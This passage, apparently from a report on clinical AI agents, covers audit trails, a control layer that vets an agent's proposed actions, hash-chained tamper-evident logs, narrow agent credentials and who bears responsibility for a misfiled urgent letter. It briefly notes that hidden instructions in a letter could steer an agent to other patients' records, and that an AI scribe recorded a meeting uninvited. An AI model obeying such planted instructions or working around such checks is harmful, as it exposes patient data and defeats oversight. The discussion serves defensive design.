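| Agent | Version 3.2, with the versions of its model and prompt | AuditEvent and Provenance: agent |
| Acting for | The practice group | Provenance: agent, on behalf of |
| Authority | Filing policy 7, which lets the agent file routine letters | AuditEvent: agent, policy; Provenance: policy |
| Decision | Routine, no task needed | No dedicated field |
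| Action | Attached the letter and added two codes | AuditEvent: action; Provenance: target |
| Technical result | Success | AuditEvent: outcome |
| Accepted by | Nobody | Provenance: no human verifier |

An investigator who compared the scan with the extracted text would find the misreading within minutes. If the group had kept only the scan, the investigator would see a clear 6.9 and might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

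The technical result is "success" because the software attached the letter and wrote the codes as instructed. It doesn't mean the agent was right to file the letter. An AuditEvent records something that happened, but the important fact here is that the agent created no task, so the decision needs an explicit entry. The group could store the decision as a separate document and link it to the AuditEvent.

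A valid AuditEvent needs only the type of event, the time of recording, who was involved and which system reported it. The standard makes the patient and the data used optional, so the group would have to make them compulsory in its own system to get a useful record.

The trail needs version numbers because a doctor may change the medication list after the agent has used it. HL7 requires a Provenance entry to identify the version of an item whenever the version matters. If a clerk later reviews the letter and approves the filing, HL7 advises adding a separate Provenance entry, so that the trail records both the agent's filing and the clerk's approval, with a time for each.

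HL7 also recommends that each system involved in an event keep its own record of it, even though this produces duplicates. If the agent's software logs a new task but the EHR has no matching entry, comparing the two logs reveals a problem that neither would reveal alone.

### Marking data written by AI

HL7 is also developing *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to marking data that AI has produced or changed. Software attaches the label "Artificial Intelligence asserted" to a whole entry or to one part of it, such as a diagnosis code in a report that a person wrote. A linked Provenance entry can identify the model, the prompt, the patient data the model used and any person who verified the result.

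The label can be attached to a diagnosis code, so in the London case it could have reached the screening service even if the summary didn't. But the guide covers only FHIR data and doesn't yet support HL7's older formats, which many hospital systems use.

The label doesn't show whether a clinician has checked the data, and the guide offers no way to detect AI involvement that the producing system hasn't declared. If the practice group's agent wrote codes without the label, they would look like a clerk's work.

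In November 2026, HL7 still described the online text of the guide as a working build, not an authorised publication. Since the draft that went to a vote, HL7 has made the label compulsory on entries that AI has influenced and added a field for how certain the AI was. That field needs care, because in the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested, stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a decision was right.

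### Checking each action before it takes effect

An audit trail is more useful if software creates the decision record before the agent acts. ClinGuard, the control layer designed by Wu and colleagues at Duke University, works this way. The agent can only propose an action, and a separate program decides whether to allow it.

When a task begins, ClinGuard saves a snapshot of the patient data that the agent will use. It then checks the agent's proposal against that snapshot and against written rules that each have a version number and a responsible owner. The program asks, in this order, whether:

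1. the agent has permission to see the data and take the action
2. every claim has a source
3. the action follows the hospital's rules
4. the proposal is complete and consistent
5. the required people have been assigned to own the task and sign it off

ClinGuard stops at the first failed check and either returns the agent's proposal for revision or blocks it and alerts a person. In the published example, an agent proposes referring a hospital patient to a nursing facility, but a required screening form is missing. ClinGuard returns the proposal, drafts a task for someone to complete the form, and records that the case manager has not yet signed off. The record also includes the options the agent rejected, such as a suitable facility outside the patient's insurance network.

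The snapshot keeps investigators from judging the agent on data it did not yet have. If a new potassium result arrives at 10:00, the snapshot shows that the agent did not have it at 09:14. But the snapshot may contain errors. If it held the misread value of 4.9, a rule that escalates high potassium would not stop the letter.

Wu and colleagues have demonstrated ClinGuard only on retrospective and synthetic data, not in live care. In one test, they introduced five kinds of fault into each of 300 proposals, such as an invented rule or an out-of-date snapshot. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the faults in proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% in those based on real hospital records. The researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own checks, so the rates don't show how well it would catch mistakes that agents actually make.

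None of the transactions in the ClinGuard tests reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms and insurance records. The tests therefore give little evidence about how ClinGuard would handle actions it should allow. ClinGuard also has no working connection for writing to a commercial EHR. Duke has a trial planned. Three of the paper's five authors are inventors on a related patent application.

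### A chain of three log entries

Someone who can edit an audit trail can hide a mistake or blame it on somebody else. ClinGuard makes later changes detectable by including in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

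The practice group's entries for the misfiled letter might look like this, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent classes the letter as routine | None | 7c1 |
| 2 | Agent files the letter without a task | 7c1 | e52 |
| 3 | Agent marks the letter as finished | e52 | b08 |

Suppose someone changes entry 1 to "urgent, sent to duty doctor" on Thursday, after the clinic calls. The hash of entry 1 is now 3f9, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1, so a program that checks the chain will find the mismatch.

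A more careful forger would also rewrite entry 2 and recalculate all the later hashes. The new chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different hash, perhaps d64. An outsider who had received b08 on Tuesday evening could tell that someone had changed the log.

| Tampering | Found by checking the chain? | Found by comparing with an outside copy of b08? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 1 only | Yes | No |
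| Delete entry 2 only | Yes | No |
| Edit entry 1 and recalculate the rest | No | Yes |
| Delete entry 3 | No | Yes |
| Write a false entry on Tuesday | No | No |

ClinGuard's design requires the hospital to send the audit trail's latest hash to an outside witness at regular intervals, use storage that can't be overwritten, and keep a read-only copy for the system's overseers. Each entry is digitally signed, so a forger would need the signing key. If the hospital sent the hash only once a day, someone with the key could still change that day's entries before the next hash went out, and the outside copy would not show the change.

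A hash cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. To check both, the group has to compare the agent's log with separate records, such as the EHR's own.

The chain needs little computing time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, checking 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. The practice group's agent processes 1,000 documents a day, so if it produced ten entries per document, that would cover ten days of work. The bigger drawback is that ClinGuard blocks every action when it can't write to the log. This prevents unrecorded actions, but a fault in the log would leave staff to process the documents themselves.

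### Whose login the agent uses

The easiest way to connect an agent to an EHR may be to give it a clinician's username and password. If the practice group did this, its access log would show one doctor opening the records for 1,000 documents a day, including at three in the morning. Nobody could tell from the log which records the doctor had opened herself. The agent would also be able to do everything her account allows, including prescribing drugs if she can.

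A shared login can also hide misuse by staff. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2024) described a hospital physician who looked at more than 3,900 patients' charts without authorisation. Access logs can help expose this because few doctors have reason to open so many charts. An agent using a doctor's login could produce as many entries in four days, and the doctor's own snooping would be hard to find among them.

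The group should give its agent a separate identity and credentials that allow only the work it has to do. For each letter, a program could issue a credential, which might expire after ten minutes, that lets the agent read one patient's record, attach a document, add codes and create a task. The EHR would then refuse a drug order from the agent, and anyone who stole the credential could reach only one patient's record for a few minutes. Sean Kelly of Imprivata, which sells access controls, similarly suggested to Bettelheim that an agent should be able to do a task only for a specified time.

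Narrow credentials also limit the damage if a letter contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to look up other patients. They don't prevent mistakes the agent makes within its permissions. The agent is allowed to file letters, so its credential would have worked normally for the misfiled one.

A separate identity for the agent shows which system acted. To show on whose authority it acted, the trail must also name the organisation that the agent represents and the person who approved its permissions. HL7's *StructureDefinition hrex provenance*, a draft US guide from 2020, requires the organisation's name whenever a Provenance entry lists a clinician or a device as a participant.

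### A permission that outlasted the job

In 2024, an Otter note-taker joined an Ontario hospital's online liver disease meeting through an invitation that should have ended 15 months earlier. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, gives the hospital's account. A physician left the hospital in June 2023 but remained on the meeting invitation, which had gone to his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy.

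In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device. The tool found the invitation in his personal calendar, joined the meeting on 23 September and recorded it without notice. The recording included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital discovered the recording when Otter's summary and a link to the transcript arrived by email.

Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have contacted Otter directly.

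The hospital believed the tool had reached no other meeting through his calendar. The best evidence would have been in his calendar and Otter's records, neither of which the hospital controlled. An organisation can't rely on its own audit trail to cover a tool it never approved.

The commissioner's office recommended auditing how the hospital removes access, including calendar invitations, when people leave. It also recommended a virtual lobby, where the host has to admit each participant. The practice group could likewise keep a list of its agents and scheduled jobs, each with an owner and an end date. When an owner leaves, the job should stop unless someone else takes responsibility for it.

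### What the law requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, already requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. They must also give each user a unique name or number to track who did what. If an agent shares a doctor's login, it is harder to tell which of them acted.

The rule predates AI agents and doesn't list what each log entry must contain. An access log might therefore meet the requirement without recording the agent's version or why it filed a letter.

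The European Union's AI Act sets more specific duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and the later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether an agent that sorts a practice's letters counts as high-risk would depend on its intended purpose and whether it qualifies as a medical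 device.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for agents that work on patient records. One patient whose order went into the VA's unknown queue waited 14 months for an appointment. If a misfiled letter took that long to be discovered, a practice that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the evidence. Logs may also matter in a court case, which can begin years after the event.

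### How much to keep

A complete trail could contain everything the model read and wrote. If the practice group's agent processed 200 kilobytes of text at each of ten steps per document, the group would store about 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary disk. A short record of 20 kilobytes per document would need about 7 gigabytes a year.

Patient privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. A full log would duplicate much of the patients' records, and anyone who gained access to the log could read that information. HL7 warns that prompts may contain sensitive information and that recording every detail of a process may not be justified after an AI system's early period of use.

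The group could store references to specific versions of the medication list and the blood results instead of copying them. A hash of each version would show whether anyone had changed it since. But references are useful only if the EHR keeps the old versions, and HL7 doesn't require every system to do so. The group would still need to copy anything that exists nowhere else, such as the text extracted from a scan.

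Hashes can also reveal private information. Someone who knew that a hash came from a potassium result could hash every plausible value and look for a match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random code to each value before hashing it, and storing the code securely elsewhere.

Audit trails also record how staff work. To establish who accepted an escalation, the group needs the doctor's name and the time. A manager could use the same entries to rank doctors by how quickly they respond. Staff who expect this may accept escalations before reading them, which would put patients at risk and make the trail less accurate.

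The group can't leave staff out of the trail, because access logs protect patients from snooping and an escalation without a named recipient may reach nobody. It could limit who may search the trail for a particular staff member's actions, require them to give a reason, such as a complaint or a safety investigation, and log those searches too. HL7 expects access to AuditEvents to be limited mainly to security, privacy and system administration, but suggests that patients could receive reports based on them. Such a report could tell a patient that an agent had filed her letter and leave out how quickly each member of staff worked.

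## Whether the person who signs off can be held responsible

When a clerk approves a letter, whether her practice can fairly hold her responsible for what then happens to the patient depends on what "responsible" means and on what she could see and do at the time. An audit trail showing when she approved the letter isn't enough to settle this.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person causes harm if it would not have happened without something she did or failed to do. She is to blame if she also fell short of what others could reasonably expect, given what she knew and was able to do. She may have a duty to explain her actions to those entitled to an account, and a duty to put things right by repairing the damage or preventing a repeat.

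Causing harm, being to blame for it, paying for it and having to explain it are separate responsibilities, and they can fall on different people. If a two-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, he causes the damage, but nobody blames him, and his parents pay for the glass. A careful surgeon whose patient suffers a rare complication is not to blame, but she still owes the patient an explanation. Legal liability is also separate, because courts decide it under their own rules.

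### A request at the end of a letter

Suppose the practice group now requires a clerk to approve documents before its agent files them. The agent estimates how likely each document is to be urgent. The doctors who run the group have set a threshold of 2%, and any document at or above it goes to the duty doctor. Documents between 1% and 2% go to a second-look queue, where a member of staff should open each one. The rest go onto a list that the clerk approves in batches.

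On Thursday, the vendor updates the model. On Saturday, a two-page hospital letter arrives about a woman's knee operation. In the last paragraph, the hospital reports that an X-ray before the operation showed a shadow on her lung, and asks the practice to make an urgent cancer referral. The old version of the model would have given the letter a 40% chance of being urgent, but the new version gives it 1.5%.

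The letter therefore goes to the second-look queue, which nobody staffs at weekends. At 08:00 on Monday, the software moves everything left in the queue to the clerk's list. She sees 60 documents, each with a one-line summary by the agent. The summary for this letter reads "Knee surgery, recovering well, no action needed". She approves all 60 in three minutes. Seven weeks later, the woman phones to ask when she will have her scan.

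| Who | What they did | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Updated the model | The old version would have sent the letter to the duty doctor |
| The doctors who run the group | Set the threshold at 2% | At 1%, the duty doctor would have received the letter |
| The practice manager | Left the second-look queue empty of staff at weekends | Someone would have opened the letter on Saturday |
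| The clerk | Approved the batch without opening the letter | She might have seen the request |

All four helped to cause the delay, so causation alone doesn't single out the clerk. But she acted last, and hers is the only name recorded beside this letter.

### The argument against the clerk

Someone who wants to hold the clerk responsible could argue as follows:

1. She had the information she needed.
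2. She had time to use it.
3. She was able to recognise the error.
4. She had the power to stop it.
5. Therefore, she answers for the result.

The argument has some force, because people normally excuse someone who couldn't have known about a danger or couldn't have prevented it, and a reviewer who meets all four conditions has neither excuse. But "answers for the result" can mean several things. The clerk may have to explain what she did even if every premise is false, but the group needs all four premises to be true to blame her. Even then, the argument doesn't show that she is the only person to blame.

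### What reviewers see

The clerk could have opened the full letter with one click, but she was reading a summary written by the agent she was supposed to be checking. The summary left out the request, and nothing else on the screen gave her a reason to open the letter. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. The clerk also didn't know that the vendor had changed the model.

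The group could show the source next to each summary, but reviewers may find a source convincing when they shouldn't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

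In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. These cases matter most for sign-off. When doctors judged that none of the cited sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more kindly. Still, the study gives little reason to think that a link to a source will keep a reviewer from accepting a plausible mistake.

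Explanations may not protect her either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the test case, the agent could have highlighted an accurate sentence about the knee to support its summary, and the clerk would still have missed the last paragraph.

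### How long a real check takes

The clerk spent about three seconds on each document. At two minutes each, the batch would have taken two hours.

Studies of other AI drafts suggest that proper checking takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save. According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts at New York University saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft and about four and a half with one. Mistakes in drafts can also slow doctors down, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes research that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. These times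 include rewriting, which the clerk doesn't have to do, so the group can't use them to work out exactly how long her check should take, though it would certainly take longer than three seconds.

Reviewers also check less when correcting a mistake is more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if that took extra effort. In the practice group's software, the clerk can approve 60 documents with one click, but to reject one she has to open it, read it, choose a doctor and give a reason.

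Whether the clerk had time depends largely on other people's decisions. If the manager allowed her 15 minutes for the batch, she couldn't have read it. If she had a free morning and clicked through the list without reading it, she did have time and is more responsible. The group can tell which happened only if it records both the time it gave her and the time she took.

### Whether reviewers spot planted errors

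Even with enough time, a reviewer may not recognise a mistake. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four drafts contained serious errors. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

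Twenty doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, four of which contained errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

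This was a small simulation with four errors and no real patients. Doctors might do better with patients they know. They might also do worse if errors are rarer in practice than in the simulation, where the researchers planted them in 22% of the drafts. Even at that rate, Biro and colleagues suggest, the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. Among the documents that the practice group's agent proposes to file, only one in 932 is urgent.

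If the group's clerks caught a third of these misses, as the doctors did, the group would miss about 243 urgent documents a year instead of 365. That would benefit 122 patients, which is a good reason to have someone check. But the record would also show a clerk's approval beside each of the 243 missed documents.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial to measure it. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, according to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group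 received correct suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The doctors who received flawed advice scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, they scored 14 percentage points below the group with correct advice, which scored 84.9%.

Training therefore did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. But the comparison group had correct advice, so some of the 14 points may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites clearer evidence from a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved without any AI advice.

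Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

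Some evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, though this comparison doesn't test whether the doctors would have caught a mistake.

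The difference may come from what the reviewer knows beyond the AI's text. A doctor who sees the patient can compare the text with what the patient tells her. The clerk has only the letter, and probably has less medical training than anyone in the trials. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* notes that patients' messages, too, typically go first to medical assistants or care coordinators for review. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong AI output, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

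### What a reviewer can stop

The clerk could have taken the letter out of the batch, but she had no control over the process that had put it on her list with a wrong summary. She couldn't have restored the old model, lowered the threshold or found someone to work at the weekend. It would also have been hard for her to put off the whole batch, because the next one was due that afternoon.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany about working with AI agents. Most expected to remain responsible for tasks they had handed over. One doctor said, "in the end it's still me who is responsible". Doctors tended to talk about answering for bad outcomes, and nurses about noticing mistakes and stepping in. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed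 by an AI system would come to the staff, not the system.

Her remark is about the duties to explain and to put things right, which staff may have even if nobody could blame them. The interviewees also thought real control depended on the organisation. They wanted clear rules about what the agent could do alone, what needed approval and when a person had to intervene. One nurse wanted to know what she could do if she disagreed with the system.

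The participants volunteered, and the interviewer gave them a definition of agentic AI at the start. They mostly described what they expected rather than what they had experienced, so the study shows where staff think responsibility will fall, not where it should. If they are right, hospitals will give staff a new kind of work, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload", and blame them when it goes wrong.

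### What the clerk owes

In the test case, at least three of the four premises look weak. The clerk had a misleading summary, a few seconds per document and no training in recognising urgent letters. She still has a duty to explain whether she opened the letter, how long she had and what the screen showed, because the group can't repair the process without that information.

An obvious objection is that she approved the letters knowing she hadn't read them. She would clearly be to blame if she had opened this one, seen the request and filed it. She didn't open it, but people can be to blame for an outcome they couldn't prevent at the time if an earlier choice of theirs left them unable to prevent it. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but he can still be blamed for the crash because he chose to drive when he was tired.

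The comparison works only if the clerk had a choice, which her signature alone doesn't show. If she asked for more time and the manager told her to approve the batches as they came, the manager chose the risk. If she never raised the problem and regularly finished her list early to go to lunch, she deserves a share of the blame.

The practice has a duty to put things right without waiting for the outcome of this inquiry. The woman needs a referral the day she phones, along with an honest account of the delay. The clerk can't provide either, so both must come from the practice.

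### When nobody seems to be to blame

If the clerk isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would produce such cases. People usually hold a machine's operator responsible for misusing it, and its manufacturer responsible if it doesn't work as promised. Both practices assume that someone could predict and control what the machine would do. When a machine changes its own rules as it works, neither the operator nor the manufacturer has that control, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

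The test case seems to fit. The vendor didn't know that its update would lower this letter's score. The doctors chose their threshold using tests of the old version. The clerk trusted a summary that looked like hundreds of correct ones.

But people can be responsible for a foreseeable kind of error without predicting the particular one. The group knew that its agent missed about one urgent document in 20, and it knew or should have known that a new model could do worse. It could have rerun the agent on its 200 old urgent letters after the update. The vendor also changed the model on a known date and could have warned the group first; the agent didn't rewrite its own rules. Matthias's argument applies more strongly to an agent that alters its own behaviour as it builds up memory over months, because then there may be no single change to test.

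Other philosophers reply that Matthias treats responsibility as a single thing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in accountability and in the duty to prevent harm, each with its own causes and remedies. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people's ordinary ways of holding each other responsible are varied enough to cover such cases. On either view, even if nobody deserved blame for the woman's delay, the group would still have to explain it, make the referral and change the process.

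### When the wrong person gets the blame

A different worry is that people will find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility, even if she had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation at her own expense.

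One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which gave them the wrong impression. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Newspapers still blamed human error.

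In 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At extreme angles, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot made the right correction, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

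The clerk is in a similar position, because the system showed her a reassuring summary and then recorded her approval. The clinicians at the US veterans' hospital were also in a similar position when a senior official blamed the orders lost in the unknown queue mainly on human error.

Elish doesn't claim that operators never make mistakes, and she gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. In the test case, the seven-week delay leaves time for a proper investigation, but the clerk is more exposed to blame than the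 technicians were because she could have opened the letter.

Elish writes about how the public and the press perceive blame, mainly in the United States, so her examples can't determine how much control a person needs before blame is fair. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish criticises this because control is now spread across people and software. Yet she also notes that highly automated flying has become much safer, so it may be useful to have one person with clear final authority, provided that she has the training and controls to exercise it.

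### Who else could answer

One proposal is to replace the clerk with a clinician, who would approve every action that could affect a patient. A doctor would know why a shadow on the lung matters. She has a professional registration to lose, and the patient can ask her for an explanation. Supporters can also argue that if the group can't afford to have a clinician read its letters, that may be a reason to process fewer of them by machine rather than to drop the check.

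But clinicians would need 31 hours a day to read the 932 documents that the agent proposes to file, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the errors when they had only 18 messages to review. The group could require approval only for letters that ask the practice to do something, but a person or system would first have to identify those letters, and the agent failed to do so here.

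Others argue, also with good reason, that people should review only the documents that the agent escalates. If staff must approve everything, they start to click "approve" without reading, and the organisation gets a false sense of safety. A nurse in Mache and colleagues' study said that "people stop questioning the system because it usually works". If staff review only escalated documents, they don't have to pretend to have read the rest. More than a quarter of the escalated documents are urgent, which is enough to keep staff reading carefully.

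The weakness of this approach is that the agent chooses what its reviewers see. In the test case, it didn't select the knee letter for review. If staff review only exceptions, somebody therefore needs to be responsible for how the agent selects them, and to check a sample of the documents it doesn't select.

A third proposal places responsibility on the organisation that designed the work. The practice group picked the vendor, the threshold, the batch size and the rota. It can see patterns that no clerk can, such as one miss a day, and it has the money to repair the damage. It also gains from the time the agent saves. If the group is held responsible for the results, it has a reason to give the clerk enough time.

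Holding the organisation responsible may leave no particular person responsible. When many people contribute to a system, it becomes hard to identify anyone responsible for its failure. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands. The organisation can apologise and pay compensation without any doctor or manager feeling obliged to change the rota. Its responsibility also shouldn't excuse a reviewer who sees an urgent request and ignores it.

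Finally, everyone in the chain could share responsibility. This fits the test case best, because a different decision by the vendor, the doctors or the manager would have sent the letter to someone who would have read it. Each of them can also fix a different weakness. But people who hold only a quarter of the responsibility may not feel responsible at all. Sharing works better if each party has its own duty. The vendor would be responsible for announcing updates before they take effect, the doctors for retesting the threshold, the manager for staffing the queue, and the clerk for reading what she signs for.

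### Items that nobody saw

If the new model had rated the letter at 0.5%, and the group still allowed auto-filing, the agent would have filed it without anyone reviewing or approving it. The argument against the clerk would then not apply to anyone.

The proposals treat this case differently. Those who want a clinician to approve every consequential action would say that the agent should never have filed the letter, and that whoever allowed auto-filing is to blame. Those who favour reviewing exceptions accept that concentrating on the riskiest documents will leave some misses unseen, and hold that whoever chose to take that risk must defend the choice. Those who hold the organisation responsible have the simplest answer, that the practice filed the letter using a machine. Under shared responsibility, the vendor, the doctors and the manager have the same duties as before, but no clerk is involved.

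A check that is unlikely to catch an error shouldn't take responsibility away from the people who set up the process. In both versions of the case, the woman waits seven weeks. In one, the doctors plainly have to answer for a threshold that let the agent file her letter unread. It would be odd if they had less to answer for in the other merely because a clerk had three seconds to stop the filing.

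If the doctors had good evidence that clerks caught nine misses in ten, however, they could reasonably have relied on the clerks. Some of the responsibility would then shift from the doctors to any clerk who was careless.

### When a signature can carry responsibility

The group can make sign-off meaningful by making the four premises true, and by stating what the signature certifies.

| Condition | What the group could do | What happened in the test case |
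|---|---|---|
| Information | Show the whole letter, and tell reviewers about model updates | The clerk saw one line and heard nothing about the update |
| Time | Limit each batch to what a person can read in the time available | She approved 60 documents in three minutes |
| Ability | Train reviewers and test them with planted letters | Nobody knew how many errors she could catch |
| Power | Let reviewers hold back a letter or a whole batch without penalty | She could hold back single letters |
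| Scope | Write down what the signature certifies | The button said "Approve all" |

Ability is the condition practices are most likely to take for granted, but they can measure it. The group could add 20 invented urgent letters to a reviewer's batches each month, marked so that the software removes them before they reach any patient's record. If she found 18 of the 20, the group would have some evidence that her review catches most urgent letters, although her true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Several months of results would narrow this range. If she found only seven, the fair response would be to change the task before blaming her. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully, which would also be a benefit.

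Limiting what each signature covers may be the easiest improvement. The clerk can reliably confirm that a letter belongs to the right patient, so she could sign only for that. A doctor or nurse would sign for the letter's urgency, but only on the smaller number of letters where the group decides a person must judge it. The software also has to make sure that a signature applies to the corrected text, which did not happen in the London case of the false diabetes diagnosis.

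The group needs a named clinical owner, a senior clinician who answers for how the agent works as a whole, because no reviewer can sign for the threshold, the updates or the rota. She would approve the threshold, have the old letters rerun after every update, see the results of the planted letters and the daily samples, and lead the search for affected patients after a fault. She could explain why the group accepted a certain rate of misses and what it did when the rate rose, though she couldn't answer for each of 1,000 documents a day.

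The NHS in England already requires a related role, the clinical safety officer. Under its clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, both the company that makes health software and the organisation that uses it must have one. Each officer must be a registered clinician trained in managing risk, and must oversee a log of possible hazards and a written case that the system is safe enough to use. In the test case, the vendor's officer should have assessed the update before Thursday, and the group's officer should have asked what happens to doubtful letters on a Saturday. A small practice might share a safety officer with others, but its clinical owner needs to know the practice's own staff and rota.

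A clinical owner could end up in the clerk's position if she is given the title but not what she needs to do the job. To answer for the agent, she needs a vendor contract that guarantees advance notice of updates, paid hours for the work, and a deputy when she is away. She also needs authority to stop the agent on a Saturday without first asking the manager, and staff who can read the letters while it is stopped.

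## Who is liable in law for a wrong triage decision

Suppose the shadow on the woman's lung turns out to be cancer. She wants compensation because the letter asking for her referral sat in the file for seven weeks after the clerk approved it unread. Some of the law is settled, such as an employer's duty to pay for harm its staff carelessly cause at work. But courts have decided very few claims about AI in patient care, so most of what lawyers say about the liability of software vendors and model developers is prediction.

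### What the patient must prove in England

In England her main claim would be for negligence. She would have to prove that:

1. the defendant owed her a duty of care
2. the defendant fell below the standard of care that the law requires
3. this failure caused her harm
4. the harm was foreseeable

AI doesn't change this list, according to *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published this legal statement on unintended harm in July 2026. The statement doesn't bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

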